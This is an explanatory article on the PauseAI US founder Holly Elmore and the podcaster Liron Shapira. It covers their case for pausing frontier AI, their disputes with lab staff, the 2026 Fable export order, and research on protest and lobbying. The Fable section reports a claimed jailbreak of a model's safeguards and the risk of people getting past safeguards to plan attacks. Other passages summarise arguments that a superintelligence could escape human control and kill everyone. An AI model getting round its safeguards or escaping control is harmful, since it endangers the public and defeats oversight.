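# Holly Elmore and Liron Shapira on protest, pausing AI and activist strategy

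## Who are Holly Elmore and Liron Shapira, and what did they discuss?

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, an American non-profit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of frontier AI, the most powerful general AI models. Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast about the risk that AI causes human extinction. Both think that risk is high and want governments to halt development of more powerful models until people know how to build them safely. Elmore has appeared on Shapira's show several times since 2024. Their two longest conversations, from September 2025 and mid-2026, are largely about other people who fear AI but either will not campaign against it or have taken jobs at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

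Elmore and Shapira are allies. In the mid-2026 interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira introduced himself as a PauseAI US member "in good standing", and Elmore recalled that he had been at protests outside AI company buildings in San Francisco. He pushes back on her, sometimes hard. But nobody from a lab takes part, and Shapira is the only person there to object when Elmore explains why her former friends behave as they do.

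### Where Elmore came from

Elmore earned her doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she organised from 2014 to 2020 for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. She then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA. AI was not her field, but she knew the arguments about it because effective altruists were an early source of money and staff for AI safety and mixed constantly with the rationalist community.

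That community grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, above all a long series of essays on clear thinking known as the Sequences, and around LessWrong, the forum he founded, which a newer team now runs. Many of the arguments about AI risk took shape there. Its members set out to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI whose aims do not conflict with human aims, so that it does no harm even if it becomes powerful enough to win any conflict. Elmore told Shapira that both communities hoped to solve this by technical means and expected everything to be fine once they had. She said she did not think hard about it at the time and wishes she had.

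Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By Shapira's account, Yudkowsky was writing around 1999 that building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, was the meaning of life. He then decided that it had to be aligned. Later MIRI gave up on building anything soon and worked only on the theory of alignment, and finally it concluded that nobody should build superintelligence for now. The institute has turned to public education and, like PauseAI US, asks for an international treaty. Shapira thinks an honest person who found a problem absurdly hard would change course in this way, while others see bitterness or hostility to technology.

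In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI companies grow their systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what goals a machine smarter than people will end up with, and that such a machine would kill everyone in pursuing those goals. They conclude that no company or country can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that governments should agree to stop everyone from trying. The book became a bestseller and won some support within the AI industry. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, disagrees with parts of it but endorsed its central warning, as he explained in Doom Debates' *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake* (2025).

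Elmore had changed course earlier, when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. She reasoned that if companies had reached fluent natural language mostly by adding computing power, there was probably no other major barrier to much more capable systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Polls then found many Americans in favour of a pause. In *Holly Elmore*, a short statement on the institute's website, she says she decided to found PauseAI US after that letter, when she saw a role for herself "that wasn't being tried".

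### PauseAI US and PauseAI Global

Two organisations share the PauseAI name, and people confuse them. The older one, here called PauseAI Global, began in Utrecht in May 2023, when the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to work against the danger from AI. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It timed many later protests to international AI summits, including one for Bletchley Park in November 2023, protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and a larger round for the French summit of February 2025. Maxime Fournes now runs the organisation, and Meindertsma chairs the board. In an appeal for support, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the organisation reported total spending of $600,000 since 2023, an organised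 presence in more than 15 countries, and 300 people at its biggest protest, in London.

Elmore's group has its own leadership and is a separate legal entity. She registered it in California as a public benefit corporation on 24 January 2024, according to company details that PauseAI posted. The international body designed its network so that national groups set their own strategy and typically have their own websites, social media accounts and legal entities, as PauseAI explains in its outline of the structure. For some time, PauseAI's website listed Elmore among the heads of national chapters.

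The relationship later soured, at least on one side. A LessWrong post is titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, and readers argue in the comments over Elmore's habit of publicly passing moral judgment on people, though the comments do not establish whether that habit caused the break. The names have also caused practical confusion. In *Best way to start a local group*, a PauseAI volunteer describes applying to start a local chapter and realising only afterwards that the application had gone to PauseAI US. It was still unanswered more than a month later. Elmore has kept the name, and NonZero Newsletter (2026) billed her under it for a conversation with the writer Robert Wright on 30 July 2026.

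PauseAI Global and PauseAI US have very similar goals. PauseAI Global wants an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy, and would allow powerful general systems to be trained only if their safety can be guaranteed. PauseAI US wants a treaty that holds until development can proceed safely and under what Elmore called "representative oversight" in a statement for the Future of Life Institute. Both groups set two conditions for lifting a pause, safety and democratic control, so a lab that proved its model harmless would meet only the first.

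PauseAI US and PauseAI Global differ more in their daily work. Elmore had expected to spend her time protesting directly against the industry, but she told Shapira that by 2026 the main work of PauseAI US had become helping constituents talk to their elected representatives. She had just moved from San Francisco to Washington for that reason. PauseAI Global coordinates campaigns across its national groups, and it has also moved towards institutions, with a conference at the European Parliament.

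### Shapira and his show

Shapira is an entrepreneur and investor who has belonged to the rationalist world for many years. His producer, Ori, says he first heard Shapira talk about the risk of powerful AI almost twenty years ago. Shapira told the story of the show in a talk to a group of online video makers, which he published as Shapira (2026), *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*. By his own description, he was mostly a guy on Twitter before the show. A live audio debate there with George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving company, encouraged him to go further. Yudkowsky had debated Hotz a couple of weeks earlier, and some listeners told Shapira that he had done better than Yudkowsky.

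Shapira started Doom Debates in mid-2024 to make more people aware that AI could wipe out humanity and to improve the quality of debate about it. He usually debates well-informed guests, asking why they think catastrophe is less likely than he does and trying to change their minds. Guests have included Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. By February 2026 the show had about 150,000 YouTube subscribers, 96 percent of them male, and one full-time employee besides Shapira. He estimated that it was at about one percent of where it needs to be.

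Shapira's format works differently with Elmore because they have no difference in belief to resolve. He mostly asks her to explain herself, restates her view in milder terms, and objects where he thinks she has gone beyond her evidence. In 2026 he told her that if she makes ten criticisms of someone, he may find two or three that are good points nobody else is making.

### The recordings

Elmore first appeared on Doom Debates in *SB 1047 AI Regulation Debate* (2024), a 56-minute episode released on 26 August 2024. She defended SB 1047, a Californian bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, against Greg Tanaka, a member of Palo Alto's city council. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to follow safety protocols and take "reasonable care" to avoid mass casualties or catastrophic cyberattacks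 on infrastructure. Elmore cited surveys of Californian voters that found 77 and 59 percent in support. These figures deserve some caution because they came from the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which both backed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Shortly afterwards, Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill had exposed divisions within the AI community. Shapira's notes for the debate listed Anthropic and PauseAI among the bill's main supporters, and OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents. Two years later, Elmore drew the divisions differently, and Anthropic was one of her chief targets.

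The next recording is from 16 September 2025, when Shapira livestreamed an unofficial launch party for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked with Elmore for 16 minutes and released the conversation separately on 11 November as *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (Shapira, 2025). According to his summary, she says that insiders in AI safety care more about their standing in tech circles than about lowering the risk, and that leading protests against the labs has strained some of her closest relationships. The chapter list also includes the safety community's resistance to public advocacy and her break with former allies who work at labs.

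Doom Debates' *Are We A Circular Firing Squad?* (2025) appeared on 27 September 2025 and lasts two hours and 42 minutes. The title refers to people who shoot each other when they should be aiming outwards. Elmore and Shapira spend close to an hour on reviews of Yudkowsky's book, the longest part of it (some 22 minutes) on the review by Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. They then discuss what they saw as the book's lukewarm reception on LessWrong. One chapter is named after Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", and another after the "missing mood", a phrase Elmore often uses for a lack of the alarm one would expect from someone's stated beliefs. In the episode notes, Shapira argues that a community which refuses to turn its beliefs into joint signals and actions ends up with members who think catastrophe quite likely and join the AI companies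 anyway.

The last recording, from 2026, is the best record of what each of them thinks, because it runs for nearly two hours and Shapira published a full transcript with it. He didn't date the page, but the contents place the recording in the summer. He speaks of nine months' hindsight on the September episode, and the two discuss the US government's move to restrict Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, a move he had already covered on another livestream on 16 June. In late June, the podcast directory Rephonic did not yet list the interview among the latest episodes of *Doom Debates!*, but the interview was online by 25 August.

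About half an hour of the conversation deals with Elmore's move, the history of the two communities, the book and the Fable affair. Nearly all the rest, some 80 minutes, covers what Shapira calls Elmore's beefs, including those with the policy writer Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI, several people at Anthropic, Yudkowsky, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and Shapira himself. Some of these quarrels were already public. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore commented on Twitter with a single word, "Sellout". *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a question-and-answer piece with her, uses that comment as its example of her manner.

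### P(doom)

Shapira asks nearly every guest for a P(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. On 2 February 2026, his own was about 50 percent over roughly the next twenty years. He said that one could use the whole range from 10 to 90 percent, and that only a figure below 10 percent makes no sense to him. He thinks AI will most likely pass beyond human control within a few years.

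Such numbers are hard to compare because people answer different questions. One of the video makers at the same talk gave a figure of about 80 percent if companies end up building superintelligence, and a lower one overall because people might still stop them. The gap between the two figures is what matters to anyone campaigning for a pause, because they are trying to make stopping the companies more likely.

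In the mid-2026 interview, Elmore put the chance of disaster at "probably 50 to 60%", up from a lower figure she could no longer remember. She gave another 15 to 20 percent to humanity simply getting lucky. That leaves 20 to 35 percent for every other way of coming through, presumably including a deliberate halt, but she did not calculate this remainder herself, and it should not be relied on. She had just told Shapira that she does not truly think in such terms. She had also said that her objection does not depend on disaster being more likely than not, though her estimate is at or above even odds. She objects because she thinks people are already living under an intolerable risk, and that judgment would hold even if her estimate were much lower.

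## Why does Elmore want a pause now, and where does Shapira differ?

Elmore finds the risk intolerable partly because a few companies are taking it on behalf of everyone else. In an early 2024 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she accepted that even big risks can be worth taking, but said people who take risks for others should keep them quite low. She would feel very differently if the whole world voted to go ahead after trying every safer route, though she is sure she would still oppose it.

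Elmore worries about extinction, but also about terrorism, mass unemployment and people losing their say in society. She likes a pause because it would hold off every kind of AI harm that has not happened yet. Shapira worries mostly about one event, the loss of control over a superintelligence. That difference explains much of their later argument.

### From the risk to a pause

Elmore told Shapira in mid-2026 that whether AI helps or harms people is "entirely a question of what it can do". She argues that an AI powerful enough to help people greatly could hurt them even more, so she doubts anyone can build one that is safe by design. She thinks good and bad outcomes differ only in how people govern the AI, so technical alignment cannot replace control by elected governments.

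This argument is a little hasty, because an alignment researcher could answer that being able to do something is different from being inclined to do it. A surgeon is able to kill any patient but almost never wants to. Elmore's narrower claim is stronger. Even if a lab built an AI that did exactly what it should, somebody would have to decide what it should do, and somebody outside the lab would have to be able to check. She points out that the people now doing technical safety work are either lab employees or outsiders who need the labs' permission to examine the models.

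So Elmore wants to stop AI development first and talk about restarting it later. She compares it to a speeding train with no brakes, and she distrusts anyone reluctant to stop it.

Some people who accept all of this would still rather wait. The blogger Scott Alexander used the term "surgical pause" for a halt timed to do the most good. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, also from early 2024, Elmore called that idea crazy. She argued that anyone who could tell where the danger begins would already have solved much of the problem, and that governments move so slowly that campaigners have to ask for a pause long before it is needed. Others told her to wait for a warning shot, an accident bad enough to alarm the public but small enough to survive. She replied that somebody has to build the movement beforehand, and that the next accident might be too large to survive.

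Elmore is right that nobody can time a pause precisely, but that doesn't mean earlier is always better, because stopping early gives up benefits. If governments had done what she asked in 2024, Shapira would not have the coding tools he now relies on every day.

### What PauseAI US asks for

The PauseAI US website, as quoted in London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?*, opens with the demand "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." Elmore told The Inside View that she wants an indefinite, global pause on developing anything more advanced than current models. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she and the host took the pause to cover the largest models, which then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but not safety research.

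Elmore's usual example of a mechanism for a pause is a limit on computing power. The chips come through more or less a single supply chain, so inspectors could track them roughly as they track nuclear material. She would model the treaty on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although she expects AI to need much closer monitoring, possibly of software as well as chips. She would also welcome lesser measures, such as licences for hardware or emergency powers to shut a model down.

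Elmore deliberately declines to draft the policy in full. She thinks the companies must give the public a reasonable guarantee of safety, and that the public has no obligation to list the conditions under which they could start again.

### The Fable order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners abroad, foreigners in the US and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Mythos has powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic had at first called it too dangerous to release broadly. Fable runs on the same underlying model, with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities.

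Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's importance. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic had a product to defend, and it said the government had offered only verbal evidence, so these statements do not establish how serious the jailbreak was.

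The restriction lasted 18 days. The department lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

Elmore and Shapira discussed the order as if it were still in force. Elmore was glad of it because many people had believed that nobody can stop a technology, and the White House had shown that it could. She also wanted society to practice stopping now, because she thought a society that keeps edging closer to danger, promising to turn back when things get really serious, never learns how. She had no sympathy for Anthropic and said the company should not have released the model if it was as dangerous as the company claimed.

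She got some facts wrong. She called the order a White House executive order, but it was a Commerce Department directive. She also said that all major releases have universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat all of a model's safeguards. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding one, although it expected somebody eventually would.

Shapira doubted that Fable was worth stopping. He thought it was probably a net gain, because defenders would use it to fix security holes faster than attackers could exploit them, and Anthropic had given the defenders a head start. He wanted to keep that question separate from the race to superintelligence, which he considers extremely reckless. In his view, each new model has so far made life better but has also brought disaster nearer. He compares this to shuffleboard, where players score more by sliding a disc closer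 to the far end of the board but lose the points if it goes over the edge, and to Icarus, who enjoys his flight more and more until the sun ruins his wings.

Four days after the order, Shapira had sounded much happier about it. In a livestream he published as *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he told the hosts, Nathan Labenz and Prakash Narayanan, that the government had acted "like a clown show", with bad motives and no thought for China or a treaty. He welcomed the ban anyway, because nobody in the industry could now claim to be untouchable. The two interviews are consistent if he was welcoming the precedent rather than the loss of the model. Asked what he would do if it were up to him, he said he would keep Fable and every earlier model and probably stop there, that same day.

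Elmore and Shapira agree about stopping but disagree about the model that is already out. Elmore told him that a released model remains dangerous for as long as people can use it, since someone might get past the safeguards on any day and plan a biological attack. She also mentioned an unnamed safety researcher who seemed to her to be describing mania after working with Fable through the night. One second-hand story is weak evidence of psychological harm. Her point about continuing danger is stronger, because it means nobody can yet conclude that Fable's release turned out safely. Shapira partly conceded, comparing the order to refusing someone another drink even though they might have driven home safely. He called that the responsible thing to do.

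The order showed that a government can force a leading lab to withdraw a commercial model at once, but it is weaker evidence that governments can pause AI than either Elmore or Shapira suggested. It restricted the use of two finished models and, according to Anthropic, did not tell the company to stop training new ones. It also applied to only one company, which obeyed within hours, whereas a treaty would have to hold for years in countries that do not trust each other.

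### Fifty rounds of Russian roulette

When Shapira said the gambles so far had paid off, Elmore replied that a person can play Russian roulette 50 times and live, meaning that past luck does not make the next round safe.

If each release carries the same independent risk *p* of catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 percent per release, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of surviving 50 releases is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. A world that took this risk, which most people would call reckless, would more often than not end up with better software and no catastrophe. The next 50 releases would still carry about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

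But a long run of safe releases is also strong evidence against a large constant risk, though only weak evidence against a small one. With a real revolver, one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has about one chance in 9,000 of surviving 50 rounds, so anyone who did survive should suspect that the gun was empty. Similarly, someone who starts out thinking a 10 percent risk per release and a 1 percent risk equally likely should, after 50 safe releases, think the 10 percent figure less than 1 percent likely. Someone who starts out evenly split between 1 percent and 0.1 percent should still think the 1 percent figure about 39 percent likely after the same 50 releases.

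The risk probably changes, too, and Elmore and Shapira both expect it to grow as models become more capable. If it does, 50 safe releases of weaker models are weak evidence that a much stronger one would be safe.

None of this settles whether to withdraw Fable. Keeping a model means weighing its benefits against the harm people may still do with it, while building the next one means taking a new risk for a new benefit. Shapira can consistently support keeping Fable and oppose building its successor, and Elmore can consistently say that the outcome of releasing Fable is not yet known.

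### Objections to a pause

Many technical critics worry that a pause would create a hardware overhang. Chips would pile up and algorithms would improve, so when the pause ended, somebody would make a dangerous jump to a model far beyond anything researchers have studied. Elmore answered in the Future of Life Institute interview that critics wrongly assume everything else would carry on as before. She argued that manufacturers would make fewer chips, because data centres buy most of them, and that many engineers would find other work. Her host suggested that gamers and cryptocurrency miners would keep demand up, but she doubted they could make up the difference. She also cited a report by the research group AI Impacts which, as she remembered it, looked for overhangs in other technologies and didn't really find any.

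She told The Inside View that the part about algorithms was the most serious technical objection to a pause. If programmers learn to do more with the same chips, a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker every year. Her answer was to tighten the limits over time, monitor algorithms too, and begin early, while there is still a gap between the best existing models and the dangerous ones. She said that a pause begun when that gap was too small would be the wrong policy, at least without targeted enforcement.

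That concession matters more now than it did in 2024. In June 2026 Shapira thought the point of no return was very close, and Narayanan put spending on AI infrastructure over the next two years at a trillion dollars or more. The more chips companies have already installed, the less it helps to cut chip production later. Elmore could fairly say that this happened because people didn't listen to her earlier, but her pause would still need much stricter enforcement than she first described.

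Narayanan also objected that, after so much investment, a pause would cause a depression. Shapira replied that the money is already spent and that existing models could still earn trillions from uses people have already found. Neither offered figures to support these claims.

People most often ask Elmore about China, saying it will build advanced AI first if only the US stops. She thinks the US should pause either way. She told the Future of Life Institute that if your neighbour is building a bomb that might blow up, you gain nothing by building another that might blow up in your own face. Even if a pause only delayed disaster, she said, everyone would have had another year. She added that the US should pause first because it is ahead, and that China had shown some interest at the United Nations in a pause, though she admitted to having no special knowledge of Chinese policy.

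Her analogy works if superintelligence escapes the control of whoever builds it, but not if China could build a very powerful AI and keep control of it, because the country that stopped would then be weaker. Supporters of a treaty can answer both fears only if each side can check on the other, and there is little trust. In June 2026 Anthropic urged the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that this came soon after the company filed to sell shares. Elmore recalled people being just as suspicious of China when it raised the subject.

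American labs face the same problem among themselves, as Axios reported in July in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Elmore doubts that competition is the root cause. She thinks even a single company with no rivals would have plenty of reasons to hurry.

Another objection to a pause is the power it would give governments. Narayanan called the Fable order a "small tyranny", selective and perhaps vengeful, and some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Elmore replies that somebody will hold this power and that she trusts the companies with it even less than the regulators. She conceded to Shapira that the order was an odd way to regulate, but complaints of unfairness to Anthropic bothered her more. This is her weakest reply. She argues for a pause in the name of democratic control, but an elected government can also act arbitrarily.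 Here officials used export controls in a way that Egan (2026), a former government legal adviser, discussed as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Campaigners who want the government to hold this much power have good reason to care how it uses it.

Critics also fear that a pause would never end, and Elmore does not rule that out. She has spoken of taking even a century to make sure. When her host at The Inside View asked what would happen if 50 years of research brought no progress, she said it would be clearer that people should stop for good. Her Future of Life Institute host objected that humanity might need advanced AI during that century to deal with pandemics or climate change, but she thought rushing to build it was much more dangerous. A few people have told her they oppose a pause because they hope AI will cure ageing before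 they die. She would be content for everyone alive to have a natural lifespan. People who expect enormous benefits from AI will not share that feeling, and she cannot tell them how long they would have to wait because she gives no test for ending the pause.

### Amodei's slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the labs Elmore criticises, asked for something that sounded similar to the pause she wants. He wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, adding that "progress will still seem fast", according to CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026). He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

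Amodei opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

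He also rejects the thinking behind the roulette argument. He writes that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers build AI systems and how well societies govern them, and isn't fixed as people used to imagine. In the terms of the earlier formula, Amodei wants to lower *p*, the risk of each release, while Elmore wants to hold down *n*, the number of releases. Lowering *p* to 0.1 percent would raise the chance of surviving 50 releases from about 60 percent to 95 percent. But relying on that requires knowing that precautions have cut the risk that far, and Elmore argues for stopping because she believes nobody yet knows this.

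Elmore and Amodei agree on more than one might expect. Two days before the Fable order, Amodei was calling for the government to have the power to stop dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. But while nobody is sure whether training is safe, Amodei's proposals let it continue unless an assessment finds a problem or the government steps in, whereas Elmore's would stop it until the developers have shown that it is safe.

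The November essay came with news that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). That is a real setback for a company in a race, but the delay is voluntary and Anthropic chose its length. Elmore said in 2024 that such measures were welcome but had no teeth.

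## Does public protest help, and why do some people who fear AI avoid it?

Elmore acknowledges that her early protests outside AI companies in San Francisco were small. She told Shapira in mid-2026 that they were still big news, and that they answered people who asked why nobody was in the street if AI was so dangerous. She thinks the protesters showed the alarm that had been missing, and that her group "seeded" the larger movement that followed.

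Elmore also thinks people need a kind of social permission. Some agree with pausing AI as soon as they hear the idea. Others feel it would be weird to oppose a new technology, and they find it easier once they have met a group that already does. For the same reason, PauseAI US held launch events for Yudkowsky and Soares's book in about four American cities. Elmore says she still hears every day of people who came to PauseAI after reading the book.

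### The protests themselves

Elmore is right that a tiny protest about AI can still make the news. On 20 October 2026 Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August, organised a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. The group wanted a freeze on AI development while Congress and the public set rules. About two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and KQED, the local public broadcaster, covered them in *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

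On 10 August, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT sent more than 30 students into the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). One sign read "OpenAI bought my Senator". PauseAI Global's biggest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

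Neither American protest won any reported concession from OpenAI. Many of the protesters were also angry about things other than extinction. In San Francisco they held signs about water and data centres, and a student organiser in Washington talked about jobs, drinking water and money in elections. Elmore would not mind, because she wants a pause to cover all of these harms. But a politician could satisfy protesters like these with a law on water use, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

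A smaller group, Stop AI, breaks the law on purpose. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after leaving PauseAI. Elmore told Fortune "I kicked them out" because they wanted civil disobedience and she didn't (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, became the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. She had helped organise a Stop AI blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to leave when police broke it up. The district attorney welcomed the verdict as a message to protesters who endanger the public, while Max Tegmark called the trial farcical (Holdo 2026, *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*).

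Others have gone on hunger strike. Reichstadter held one outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025, and on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of another there. Pho (2026) observed in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that AI safety advocates talk about the apocalypse but are mostly not open to drastic measures.

Elmore criticizes other people for a "missing mood", a calm that doesn't match the danger they describe, but the same criticism could be made of her. Someone could fairly ask why she spends her days arranging meetings with congressional staff if she puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 percent. She would answer that meetings work better than blockades. That's a good answer, but a quiet researcher at a think tank could give a similar one, so a calm manner is poor evidence that somebody doesn't believe what they say.

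### What protests have done for other causes

The effects of a protest are hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to get around this problem. They studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the US on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places and not others, more or less by chance. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, more people came to share its views, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester brought in well over one extra Republican vote. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

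The Tea Party rallies changed both elections and lawmakers' votes, which is about the best evidence Elmore could have that protest works. But the Tea Party had hundreds of rallies and a major party ready to take up its cause, and nobody has shown that two dozen people outside an office can have the same effect.

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats in presidential elections by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Violence by protesters turned news coverage and public concern towards law and order. Wasow used rainfall to estimate that violent protests in 1968 shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to decide that year's election.

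Stop AI's tactics fall between those two, since a blockade is illegal and disruptive but not violent. Whether Stop AI helps or hurts PauseAI depends on the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in which 2,772 people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported the moderate group more when another group in the movement used radical tactics, because the moderates then looked less extreme. Radical demands did not have this effect.

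Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. The study had no control group, so other events in those weeks could have contributed.

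Stop AI may help Elmore by contrast, but only if the public can tell the groups apart. Readers who confuse PauseAI US with PauseAI Global are likely to confuse either of them with Stop AI, and would then see no contrast. She was probably right to separate from Stop AI's founders early and to say so in public.

### From San Francisco to Washington

Elmore now thinks the street protests have achieved much of their purpose. People treat AI danger as a mainstream subject and other groups hold the protests, so she wants PauseAI US to work on what she called "quality contacts with elected officials". She told Shapira that she is part of an exodus of people giving up on persuading tech insiders and turning to government. In April 2026 she was already in Washington for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

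Some experimental evidence supports this choice. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan and randomly chose which state legislators would get calls from constituents. Those who got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, a large effect for a few phone calls. But hardly anyone lobbies against an anti-bullying bill, whereas AI companies have a great deal of money and strong reasons to oppose a pause. A member of Congress would also be voting on something far more costly than a school policy.

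Elmore bases her case for lobbying on public support. "We have the public on our side," she told Shapira, putting support at 60 to 80 percent depending on which part of her platform pollsters ask about. Polls match both ends of that range. In spring 2025 Gallup asked some 3,100 American adults to choose between two policies, and 80 percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, of whom 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it is proven safe and controllable.

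These questions don't closely match what PauseAI US asks for. Someone can want safety rules without wanting development to stop, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of support for a pause. The 64 percent figure is more relevant, but the question didn't mention a treaty, lost jobs or China. The institute that paid for the survey also campaigns on the issue and, according to Goldman, is PauseAI Global's largest single funder. Elmore can fairly claim that most Americans want AI companies held back until they can show their systems are safe, but not yet that 60 to 80 percent would back her treaty after hearing the arguments against it.

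People can also tell pollsters they are worried about AI and then vote on other issues. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already consider the pace of AI dangerous, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". Wiblin, who works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks governments would act if they knew voters cared that much, because politicians dread being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. If this is right, it is a good reason for Elmore's move. A voter who takes the trouble to visit a congressional office shows how much the issue matters to them more convincingly than a poll answer can.

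### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Elmore was on her way to that demonstration on 10 April 2026 when somebody attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail over the fence and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

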